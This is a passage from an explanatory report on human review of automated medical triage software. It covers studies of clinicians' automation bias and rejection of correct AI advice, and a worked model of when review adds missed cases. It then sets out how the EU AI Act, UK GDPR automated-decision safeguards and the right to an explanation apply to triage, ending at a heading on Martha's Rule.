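*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this happens. It tested CORA, a system that answers medical questions and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

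When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. This depended heavily on whether the doctor thought any of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and because the doctors themselves judged which sources were supportive, harder questions might explain part of the difference.

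The same thing could easily happen with the woman's request. A screen that showed "low urgency: nausea, no chest pain" would give the GP two true facts that both seem to support the outcome. The GP would have to notice the fact missing from the explanation.

Warning doctors about unreliable recommendations may work better than giving them reasons for each one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendation contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing each recommendation's estimated accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

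The trial's designers calculated the traffic-light ratings by averaging the judgments of three different language models. Averaging helps catch a mistake only if the models don't share it. The models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted more easily than one that language models tend to make. If all three associate nausea with stomach bugs, the woman's pharmacy outcome could get a green rating.

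### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers who worry about automation bias may overcorrect. TechTarget reports that the nurses at UMass Memorial Health were sceptical of its emergency triage tool before its wider rollout. Scepticism is useful when the software is wrong, but reviewers who distrust all its output will also reject correct warnings.

The trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews may be an example. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

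*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows the rejections more directly, in an experiment closer to emergency triage. Under time pressure, 35 doctors and other clinicians from emergency medicine, surgery and critical care decided whether each of 12 simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or both. In some cases, a simulated AI system gave recommendations, and the researchers made three-quarters of them correct.

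Clinicians made better decisions with the AI's recommendations than without any AI support, but they often ignored good advice. When they had already chosen a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched in only 15 of 66 decisions. They were better at resisting bad advice, and switched from a right answer to a wrong recommendation in 2 of 31 decisions. In about a third of decisions, they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but their actual accuracy was between 64% and 68%.

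People without medical training also tended to stick with their first judgment when deciding what care they needed. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports that when they were right and a symptom-assessment app was wrong, they kept the right answer in 72% of cases, but when they were wrong and the app was right, they switched to the right answer in only 37%. Where the patient is the only human check on the software, someone having a heart attack who believes she has a stomach bug may dismiss a correct warning without any clinician knowing.

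Even careful human review may add little to some decisions. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, emergency nurses predicted which patients would need admission with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for a machine-learning model. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's was no better than using the model alone, epocrates reports. But predicting admission is a narrower task than judging urgency, and a nurse can notice things about a patient that aren't needed to predict admission.

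### Time pressure, experience and rare mistakes

Hurried people tend to stick with whatever they saw or decided first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with people who were not experts in the task. In one, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were more likely to adjust their answers far enough from the prediction when it was wrong. In the other, participants decided for themselves first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation.

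These results make it hard to design a screen for a busy practice. If the GP sees "routine" before she reads the woman's answers, she may accept it because she lacks time. If she has to choose a level first, she may ignore a correct warning that appears later. In a third experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the recommendation first than when they chose first, with similar accuracy. More time per request would probably help with either order, but rearranging the screen can't provide it.

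Experienced reviewers are better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still follow many of them. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, according to Sánchez. A surgical trainee in the study of injured children said that in real life they might be more afraid to contradict the AI, because they assumed its developers had trained it to the best standard. A receptionist reviewing triage outcomes might well feel the same.

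Reviewers who rely on software every day may also lose skill. Nineteen experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did before their clinics introduced AI. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Sánchez treats this as only an early signal, because the study covered three months before and three months after the change, and other changes could explain the fall. No similar study of triage appears to exist, but a GP who reads only the requests that software has flagged gets less practice assessing the rest.

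Rare mistakes are harder to study. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, and half of the cases given to the flawed-advice group in Qazi and colleagues' study contained errors. Triage software in use should be wrong about serious illness much less often. If it sent one emergency to a pharmacy for every 5,000 requests, a GP who reviewed 240 requests each working day would see such a case about once a month. After approving thousands of outcomes without incident, she might be paying less attention than a doctor in an experiment, who meets a mistake every few minutes.

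People and software can still work well together when the cases they are looking for are rare. In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit AI because a reader can quickly check the spot that the software has marked. A GP checking an inbox has no such mark to point out a request that the software has wrongly called routine.

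### When review helps and when it harms

Catching the software's misses and wrongly lowering its correct flags have opposite effects, so the value of review depends on how often each happens. The expected number of urgent cases that remain missed after review is:

U[m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w]

Here U is the number of urgent cases, and m is the software's miss rate, the share of those cases that it wrongly rates as non-urgent. The reviewer catches a share c of those misses but wrongly downgrades a share w of the urgent cases that the software flagged correctly.

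Suppose software triages 1,000 requests, 50 of them urgent, and misses 10% of the urgent ones. It flags 45 and misses 5. If a reviewer checks every request and catches 40% of the misses, she corrects 2 and leaves 3. If she also wrongly downgrades 4% of the 45 correct flags, she adds an average of 1.8 misses. The total is then 4.8, so her review prevents an average of only 0.2 missed cases per 1,000 requests.

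The next table shows the same reviewer with different software. All the numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages over many batches of 1,000 requests.

| Software's miss rate | Missed without review | Rescued by the reviewer | Wrongly lowered by the reviewer | Missed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 6 | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

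Review prevents nearly a third of misses with the worst software but more than doubles them with the best, even though the reviewer is equally skilled in each case. With better software, she has fewer misses to catch and more correct flags that she could wrongly lower. Review reduces misses only if mc is greater than (1 − m)w, where m is the software's miss rate, c is the share of those misses she catches, and w is the share of correct flags she lowers. With a 10% miss rate, c has to be more than nine times w, and with a 2% miss rate, more than 49 times.

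In practice these rates affect one another. A reviewer who learns that the software is very reliable may override it less. She would then lower fewer correct flags, and so do less harm than the last row suggests, but she would also catch fewer misses.

The experiment on injured children suggests how large w can be. When clinicians could see a recommendation, they reached the right answer in 36 of the 71 decisions where it was wrong, and a wrong answer in 69 of the 203 where it was correct. Using those proportions for c and w would raise the number of misses in the main example from 5 to about 18. Ordinary triage shouldn't be nearly that bad, because most of the experiment's decisions were deliberately borderline and some of the correct recommendations were not to intervene. But having doctors as reviewers doesn't guarantee that w is close to zero.

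Published under-triage rates also need care when used to estimate m, the share of urgent patients missed. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found rates from 2% to 17.2% of all patients assessed. The highest rate represents 151 of the 877 Omaolo cases. Nurses considered 344 of the 877 urgent, and the checker gave the same rating in 70.9% of those, so its miss rate could have been as high as 29%. The misses also varied in seriousness, but the formula counts delayed care for a heart attack the same as delayed care for an ear infection. The researchers examined 21 critical assessments individually and found that none had compromised a patient's safety.

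If reviewers can raise urgency levels but not lower them, w is zero, so review can't add misses, and the 5 misses in the main example fall to 3. But reviewers also can't take non-urgent patients off the urgent list. If the software flags 190 of the 950 non-urgent patients, they all stay on the list with the 45 patients it flagged correctly. A GP who notices the woman's jaw pain and raises her level would be adding her to a list of 235 people, so the GP would do better to phone her at once.

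## What does the EU AI Act require of triage systems?

The EU AI Act tries to regulate reviewers' software, training and workload, which partly determine how well they catch mistakes. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. The provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which in triage is usually the hospital or practice using the system, must assign suitable people to oversee it.

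The act doesn't bind an NHS practice treating patients in England, although a British supplier has to comply if it sells its system in the EU. If the woman with the aching jaw lived in Munich and her practice used a fixed series of questions like NHS Pathways, the act probably wouldn't apply, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Software that uses machine learning or a language model counts as AI, and the act can class it as high-risk in two ways.

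### Two routes to high-risk status

One route to high-risk classification is Annex III, a closed list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical aid, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make it clearer that the last phrase refers to software that triages patients, although read literally it describes software that dispatches triage systems.

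The other route to high-risk status, Article 6(1), depends on product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale, carries out this assessment for medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that all devices need a notified body except those in class I, the lowest risk class, that are neither sterile nor used for measuring. The device rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, so most triage software that counts as a medical device should be high-risk under Article 6(1).

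A supplier can't easily avoid this by marketing triage as a way to save staff time. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the AI Act in July 2026 so that software used only for service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health still is.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are useful for predicting how regulators will classify a product but are, by their own terms, not binding. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

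### Adding a human does not change the classification

Human oversight is one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it doesn't keep a system from being classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Under data-protection law, by contrast, a decision with meaningful human involvement no longer counts as "solely automated".

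The Commission treats emergency-call software as high-risk if it analyses a call to help the call-taker judge its severity, or if it flags life-threatening calls in a queue, even though a person makes the decision in both cases. A tool that transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't classify the call.

A provider can exempt an Annex III system if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, and a human's role may help to prove this. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling includes predicting someone's health, so nearly all triage software is probably ineligible. The Commission gives the example of an exempt tool that shows a commander at an emergency site the casualties' locations and body temperatures, without evaluating who needs help first.

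The table compares the four arrangements of automated triage with the closest examples in the Commission's draft, on the assumption that the system is not a medical device. The last column is inferred from those examples.

| Arrangement | Closest example | Likely position under point 5(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that only the patient sees | A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service is high-risk | High-risk if it serves an emergency service; unclear for a GP practice |
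| A ranked queue for staff | Software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue is high-risk | High-risk for emergency calls; unclear for GP requests |
| Automatic routing or booking | Software that schedules medical appointments is not high-risk | Not high-risk if it only schedules; unclear if it also assesses urgency |
| A hospital tablet, with a nurse who confirms the level | Software that prioritises emergency department patients is high-risk | High-risk, even if the nurse checks every patient |

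The emergency department example is a little artificial because it describes a system that prioritises patients "without performing clinical assessment", and useful prioritisation nearly always involves some clinical assessment. A system like TriageGO, which estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, would probably count as a medical device if sold in the EU.

### Is GP triage "emergency" triage?

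The woman's practice in Munich is not an emergency service, and most of its online requests concern coughs, rashes and prescriptions. The Annex III list is exhaustive, so a court shouldn't stretch "emergency healthcare" to cover all healthcare. The Commission also excludes appointment scheduling because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies, and that reason would apply to many GP requests.

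But a GP triage system that can tell a patient to call an ambulance has to separate the few emergencies from the routine requests, much as the mental health chatbot does. The Commission considers the chatbot high-risk partly because it "provides a first emergency triage function" and could misclassify people. Both reasons also apply to a GP triage system that could mistake a heart attack for a stomach bug.

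Whether the act applies might depend on the provider's stated purpose. A provider could state in its instructions and marketing that the product is not for emergencies, and many online forms already carry such a warning. The warning would be more convincing if the software never assessed urgency at all. If it screens every patient for chest pain, the provider plainly expects some emergencies. It would be unfortunate if a provider could escape the act by removing the screening, because that would make the product more dangerous.

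Suppliers also can't qualify for the scheduling exclusion by splitting the product in two. The Commission would treat several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A booking module that acts on an urgency level from a separate classifier would be part of the triage system.

This uncertainty leaves many products unaffected, because software that assesses a patient's symptoms will often be a medical device anyway. It matters most for tools that sort requests without a medical purpose, such as one that sends requests for sick notes to the administrative team and everything else to the GP. Such a tool is probably not high-risk by either route. Point 5(a) of Annex III separately covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. A patient could invoke it if software refused them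 an appointment altogether, although deciding how soon someone needs care is different from deciding whether they are entitled to it.

### Does a medical device also fall under Annex III?

A hospital tablet that assesses symptoms could meet both tests. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying the two routes concurrently. Paragraph 331 supports this reading by providing that point 5(d) systems that qualify as medical devices "shall also be classified as high-risk" under Article 6(1) if they meet its conditions. But it also provides that systems are high-risk under Annex III if Article 6(1) does not apply, and paragraph 335 assigns to Annex III the emergency triage systems that "do not constitute medical devices". Those passages make point 5(d) look like a fallback for products that device law doesn't cover.

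The amended act supports the concurrent reading. Under a new part of Article 43(3), the provider of a system that is covered by device law and also falls within an Annex III category follows the assessment procedure in device law. This rule would be unnecessary if a medical device could never fall within Annex III. But it only determines which procedure to follow, so it doesn't prove that every Annex III duty applies to devices.

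Whether point 5(d) applies concurrently or only as a fallback matters to patients because some duties attach only to Annex III systems. These include a hospital's duty to tell patients that it is using the system, the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27, and the right to an explanation in Article 86. If point 5(d) were only a fallback, a hospital using software that assesses symptoms in detail would owe its patients less than one using a cruder tool that sorts them without clinical assessment. Device law partly makes up for this by requiring clinical evidence, but a patient wouldn't learn from that evidence that software put her at the back of the queue. The concurrent reading avoids this odd disparity between hospitals.

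### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 applies to systems that are high-risk by either route. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that the omnibus left the article's 2024 wording unchanged. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must also supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

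They must be able to **understand the system's capacities and limits** and monitor how it works. The provider of the woman's triage form should tell the practice that the software never uses the medical record, so that the GP knows to open it. Monitoring includes noticing unexpected changes, such as a jump in pharmacy outcomes after an update. A GP couldn't see that from one patient's screen, so the provider should supply totals for each type of outcome, and the practice should assign someone to review them.

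Reviewers must be able to **remain aware of automation bias**. This is probably the weakest of the five duties, because awareness is easy to provide and may not change much. The AI-trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial still did worse when they had access to flawed advice. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to measure how often reviewers follow wrong outcomes. It also mentions only relying too much on the software, although reviewers can reject good advice, as in the experiment about injured children. A provider that took the duty seriously could test its screen with planted errors before selling it, and count how often reviewers accept wrong advice and reject good advice.

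They must be able to **interpret the output correctly**. TriageGO's less urgent levels depend on the probability of admission to hospital, so a nurse who took level 4 to mean "not dangerous" would be misreading it. The provider has to make the meaning clear, and the hospital has to teach it to staff. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what might help, so it seems to allow a system that gives no reasons for individual outcomes. It is unclear whether showing only the word "routine" would be enough for triage.

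The people overseeing a triage system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use the system at all, in any particular situation. If the system ranks patients in a queue, the provider can make this possible with a control for moving them up or down. If it books appointments automatically, the provider can build a cancellation control and an alert to the patient, but the practice needs someone to phone patients who don't read the alert. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to look at each outcome before it takes effect, so a practice could have the power to reverse every booking and use it only when someone happens to notice a mistake.

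Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to **intervene in it or stop it** safely. Patients keep arriving after a hospital turns off its triage software, so the provider should make sure that half-finished requests remain visible and that the online form tells new patients to phone. The hospital also needs nurses who can triage without the software, which could become harder for them after three years of using it every day.

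Providers have little official help so far in complying with these rules. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the act. Because the published standard doesn't cover human oversight, providers currently have to interpret Article 14 themselves when they design features such as an override button.

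### What the hospital or practice must do

Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support may turn out to be the most important of these. The GP with 30 seconds per request has the competence and authority to overrule any outcome, but hardly the time. The act doesn't define support or set a minimum time, but it would be hard to argue that she has the support she needs.

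The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put patients at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider. If the woman's practice learned that its software had sent her to a pharmacy when she was having a heart attack, and that she had suffered serious harm, it would have to report the case. But the practice may never find out, because the hospital that treats her may not tell it that she had used its software the day before.

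Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. Six months is a short time for a patient who discovers a triage mistake during a later hospital stay, so a careful deployer would keep the logs longer if data-protection law allowed it. A hospital that controls the system's input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

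Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. This would cover a public hospital and probably a GP practice treating publicly insured patients. The assessment must describe how and how often the hospital will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the hospital will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the act.

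Much of this overlaps with the data protection impact assessment. The omnibus lets the deployer refer to that document or copy in the relevant parts, and it requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire that makes this easier. Reusing a statement such as "a clinician reviews all outcomes" saves work but does not make the statement more accurate.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products. The EU text doesn't specify which date applies to a triage device that is high-risk under both routes. If the routes apply concurrently, the Annex III duties should arguably start in December 2027, but a provider could reply that it isn't sensible to complete half of a single assessment eight months early.

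Until then, the act requires little relevant to oversight in triage. Hospitals have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the omnibus also removed their duty to ensure any particular level of it.

If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private clinic could still be using an exempt triage system in 2035. Triage software usually changes often, so the exemption might not last that long in practice. However, it gives providers a reason to delay major improvements. It is unclear whether retraining a classifier on new patients would count as a significant change.

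### Would the medical device reform weaken Article 14?

At present, Article 14 applies directly to high-risk medical devices, and their conformity assessments must cover it. The industry body MedTech Europe says that during the omnibus negotiations the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into product law, but that the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. Only the AI requirements for machinery moved into product law.

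The Commission could still narrow Article 14 for devices without further legislation. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where it will limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equal or better protection. This power doesn't cover Articles 26 and 27, so the Commission can't use it to release hospitals from their own duties.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of the device rules that would go further. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make those rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices. An expert quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, said that the AI Act's requirements would effectively move into Annex I of the device regulations, which lists what a device must do to be safe. Devices would be listed in Section B of the AI Act's own Annex I, and almost none of the act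 applies directly to products in that section. Article 14 would then apply to devices only to the extent that the Commission wrote similar requirements into device law. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* says the Commission would update the device requirements while "taking into account" the AI Act, which is a looser obligation than copying the act's requirements.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar plan during the omnibus negotiations, arguing that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. That may be too pessimistic about the design obligations. When the omnibus moved machinery to Section B, it required the Commission to update machinery law by August 2028 with rules that reflect Article 14 and the act's other design requirements. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices,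 a triage system would still need an override control and a clear account of its limits.

The hospital's duties are more at risk. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over for machinery doesn't include Articles 26 and 27, and device law mainly regulates manufacturers. A hospital might therefore have a triage system with a well-designed override button but no duty under the AI Act to give nurses the training and time to use it. The hospital's duties might survive for emergency triage if point 5(d) continued to apply to devices separately, so the reform would make the dispute over the two routes much more important.

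The reform might also reduce the number of triage systems that are high-risk. Article 6(1) covers only devices that need a third-party assessment, and Osborne Clarke notes that proposed changes to the classes for medical software could alter which products need one from a notified body.

None of this is settled. The Council adopted its position on 8 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The association represents German testing organisations, so it has an interest in mandatory testing. It warned that the Council's text would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the European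 Union (2026), and the two institutions must then agree on a text. They could finish before August 2028, and Article 14 might then never apply directly to triage software that is high-risk only as a medical device.

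## How can a patient challenge a triage decision in time?

The override button that Article 14 requires is for staff. The woman with the aching jaw, who is at home with a message referring her to a pharmacy, can't use it. She has a few hours at most to persuade someone else to overrule the software.

To fully challenge a triage decision that sends her to a pharmacy, a patient has to know that software made it, learn why, add the facts it missed, reach a person who can change the decision, and get it changed while treatment can still help. If she is getting worse, she could skip the first two steps and phone, but she'll only do that if something makes her doubt the advice.

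### What would she need to know?

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, by the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2020), argues that patients can't use a right to disagree with an AI diagnosis unless they have enough information to say what might be wrong with it. The paper lists thirteen items under four headings, which the table applies to the woman's triage outcome.

| What she could contest | Information Ploug and Holm require | What it might reveal to her |
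|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Types of data and where they came from | The software used this morning's answers and not her medical record |
| Bias | Training data, who labelled them, and tests for bias | Whether developers tested it on women who have heart attacks without chest pain |
| Performance | Accuracy, how testers measured it, key inputs, alternatives, and what would prompt a new decision | Nausea lowered her estimated risk, a heart problem was still possible, and worsening pain should change the advice |
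| Division of labour | The software's role, the professionals' role, and who is responsible | Nobody read her answers, and the practice is responsible for the outcome |

Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, a clinician who uses AI advice must always tell the patient so, but can leave the rest of the thirteen items of information until the patient asks. That works for a diagnosis because the patient can usually question a doctor, but in automated triage there may be nobody to ask.

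A few of the items would therefore be more useful in the original message. It could say that software chose the advice, that nobody has read her answers, that the software can miss heart problems, and that she should call 999 if she has pain in her chest, arm or jaw. She would recognise the last item immediately. But patients with colds would get the same warning every time and might stop reading it.

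The account also sets no deadlines, which matter more for triage than for a diagnosis that a patient can query next week. Holm (2024) has since proposed further rights, including a second opinion and human-only care. Human-only care would help the woman only if she chose it before filling in the form.

### Four safeguards and a one-month limit

In the UK, Article 22C of the UK GDPR applies when software takes a significant decision on its own. The practice must give the patient information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains what each safeguard involves.

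The information has to be about her case. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that repeating a privacy notice isn't enough. An explanation such as "you reported nausea and no chest pain, which suggested a minor stomach problem" might be specific enough, but "our system considers your symptoms" would not. The practice must also explain how to object, and the ICO says it should do this when it gives her the decision.

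The patient makes representations by giving her side, including facts the practice may have missed, such as her diabetes. For human intervention, the ICO wants a suitably qualified reviewer who can change the outcome and who considers the patient's new evidence as well as the data the software used. This instruction is clearer than the one for reviewers who check an outcome before it takes effect. Under it, the reviewer would consider her diabetes even if the software never used her record.

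The ICO says least about the right to contest a decision. There must be a process for doing so, but it needn't be complicated. Since the ICO expects people to use all three rights at once, a practice could probably provide for them with one button under the outcome, labelled "Ask a clinician to look at this again".

After she presses it, the practice must act "without undue delay" and within a month at the latest, though it can take two more months if the request is complex or she has made several. A month is reasonable for a refused loan, but in triage "undue delay" should mean something much shorter, and a practice that left the request unread for three weeks would struggle to defend itself by citing the one-month limit. But the ICO gives no example from health care, so a practice designing its process has only that limit as a guide.

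Ministers could fix this by making regulations under Article 22D(3), added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, about how and when organisations must provide the safeguards. They could, for example, require a clinician to answer a challenge to a triage outcome within an hour. The same act lets the police withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security, but they must then have a human reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, without the person affected having to ask. A similar rule would suit patients who don't know that anything is wrong, though a practice with enough staff to reconsider every outcome promptly could just as well review them all beforehand.

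### How a GP's review removes the safeguards

If a GP reads the woman's answers properly, opens her record, and mistakenly agrees that she should go to a pharmacy, the review still counts as meaningful human involvement. Article 22C then no longer applies, and the woman loses all four safeguards.

This makes some sense, because a doctor has already done what human intervention is meant to do, and the woman can question the doctor's judgement as she could if no software existed. But she may not know that the software suggested the pharmacy first, and the experiments with planted errors show that such suggestions can mislead doctors. Article 22C would not apply here, though Ploug and Holm's duty to disclose AI advice still would.

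A hurried review is worse for the patient, because a practice that believes its 30-second checks are meaningful will send no notice and offer no way to contest the decision. A court might later decide that the checks were a token gesture and that she had these rights all along, but that would be too late to help her contest the decision when she needed to. A practice could avoid the problem by showing every patient the same button for contesting a decision, whether a person or software made it.

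### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest an automated decision. This right applies when the organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make the decision. If a national law authorises the decision instead, the patient's rights depend on the safeguards in that law.

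The article doesn't mention an explanation, but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court of Justice found a right to one in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which covers the right of access. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little about how it had reached the rating, and the information it did send suggested that her credit was very good.

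The Court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. They need to understand the reasons before they can contest them. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result.

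That kind of explanation could work very well in triage. With the invented classifier from earlier, the practice could tell the woman that she would have got a same-day appointment if she had reported jaw pain without nausea. Almost any doctor who read that would see that something was wrong with the software.

Suppliers can't override the right to an explanation just by calling their method a trade secret. If the organisation thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A GP practice would be wise to require the supplier's help with this in the contract.

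The case also shows that a challenge can take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. The EU judgment came in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna.

### Article 86 and medical devices

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a separate right to an explanation when a hospital or practice bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the patient considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the hospital or practice to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

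Unlike the right in CK's case, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a patient could use it even if a nurse had reviewed and accepted the software's urgency level. It doesn't give the patient a right to a new decision, though, and she probably can't rely on it before December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

Article 86, on its plain wording, does not cover a triage tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Whether it covers tools in emergency departments depends on whether a device can also be an Annex III system, which is unsettled. The woman at the Munich practice has an even weaker claim, because GP triage may not count as emergency triage. If a GP there meaningfully reviewed her outcome, she might have no right to an explanation under either law, even though the software had influenced the GP, and that gap seems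 hard to justify.

### Minutes, hours and weeks

Suppose the woman is in England, sends her form at 8.10 on 2 March and gets the pharmacy message two minutes later. This example uses invented times and the usual deadlines.

| When | What she could do | Could it change her care? |
|---|---|---|
| 8.12 | Press a button asking a clinician to look again | Yes, if someone is watching for these requests |
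| 8.15 | Call 999 | Yes |
| 8.30 | Phone the practice or fill in the form again | Yes, if she mentions her jaw and someone acts on it |
| 9.15 | Describe her symptoms to the pharmacist | Yes, if the pharmacist suspects her heart |
| Afternoon | Go to an emergency department because she feels worse | Partly, because some of the damage is done |
| 2 April | Receive the practice's response under Article 22C | No |
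| 2 June | Receive that response after an extension | No |
| Within 12 months | Complain to the practice | No, but it may protect other patients |
| Within three years | Start a negligence claim | No, but she may get compensation |

Only steps taken on the first day could save her, and most of them have nothing to do with data-protection law. The button is the exception, but it can help only if the practice treats pressing it as a clinical request. If pressing it emails the data-protection officer instead, she would do better to phone.

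Phoning can also fail, because a receptionist who sees "pharmacy" on the screen may simply repeat it. The woman would have a better chance if she said that her jaw hurt and asked for a clinician, but she'd have to know that the jaw pain mattered.

If a patient with nausea and jaw pain began the form with nausea, filling it in again beginning with jaw pain could work, because she'll get different questions and perhaps an ambulance. Patients may learn to do this, and some will exaggerate, which would make the software's information less accurate for everybody. Calling 999 is the right route for a suspected emergency, although the answers to scripted questions will probably affect how soon an ambulance comes.

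The later routes are slow. An NHS patient normally has 12 months to complain, and the practice should acknowledge the complaint within three working days. If its final answer doesn't satisfy her, she can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in procedure. To claim negligence, she would have to show that her care fell below a reasonable standard and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. The second point can be difficult to prove, because some heart muscle might have died even if an ambulance had come at 8.30.

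An explanation is much more useful at this stage than it was that morning. It could show that the software ignored the jaw pain, or that nobody opened the form. The Court of Justice also noted in CK's case that access to information helps people claim compensation under the GDPR. One patient's challenge can also expose a fault that affects thousands. The ICO sensibly advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change contested decisions, but that figure excludes patients who never realised they had something to contest.

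### Martha's Rule

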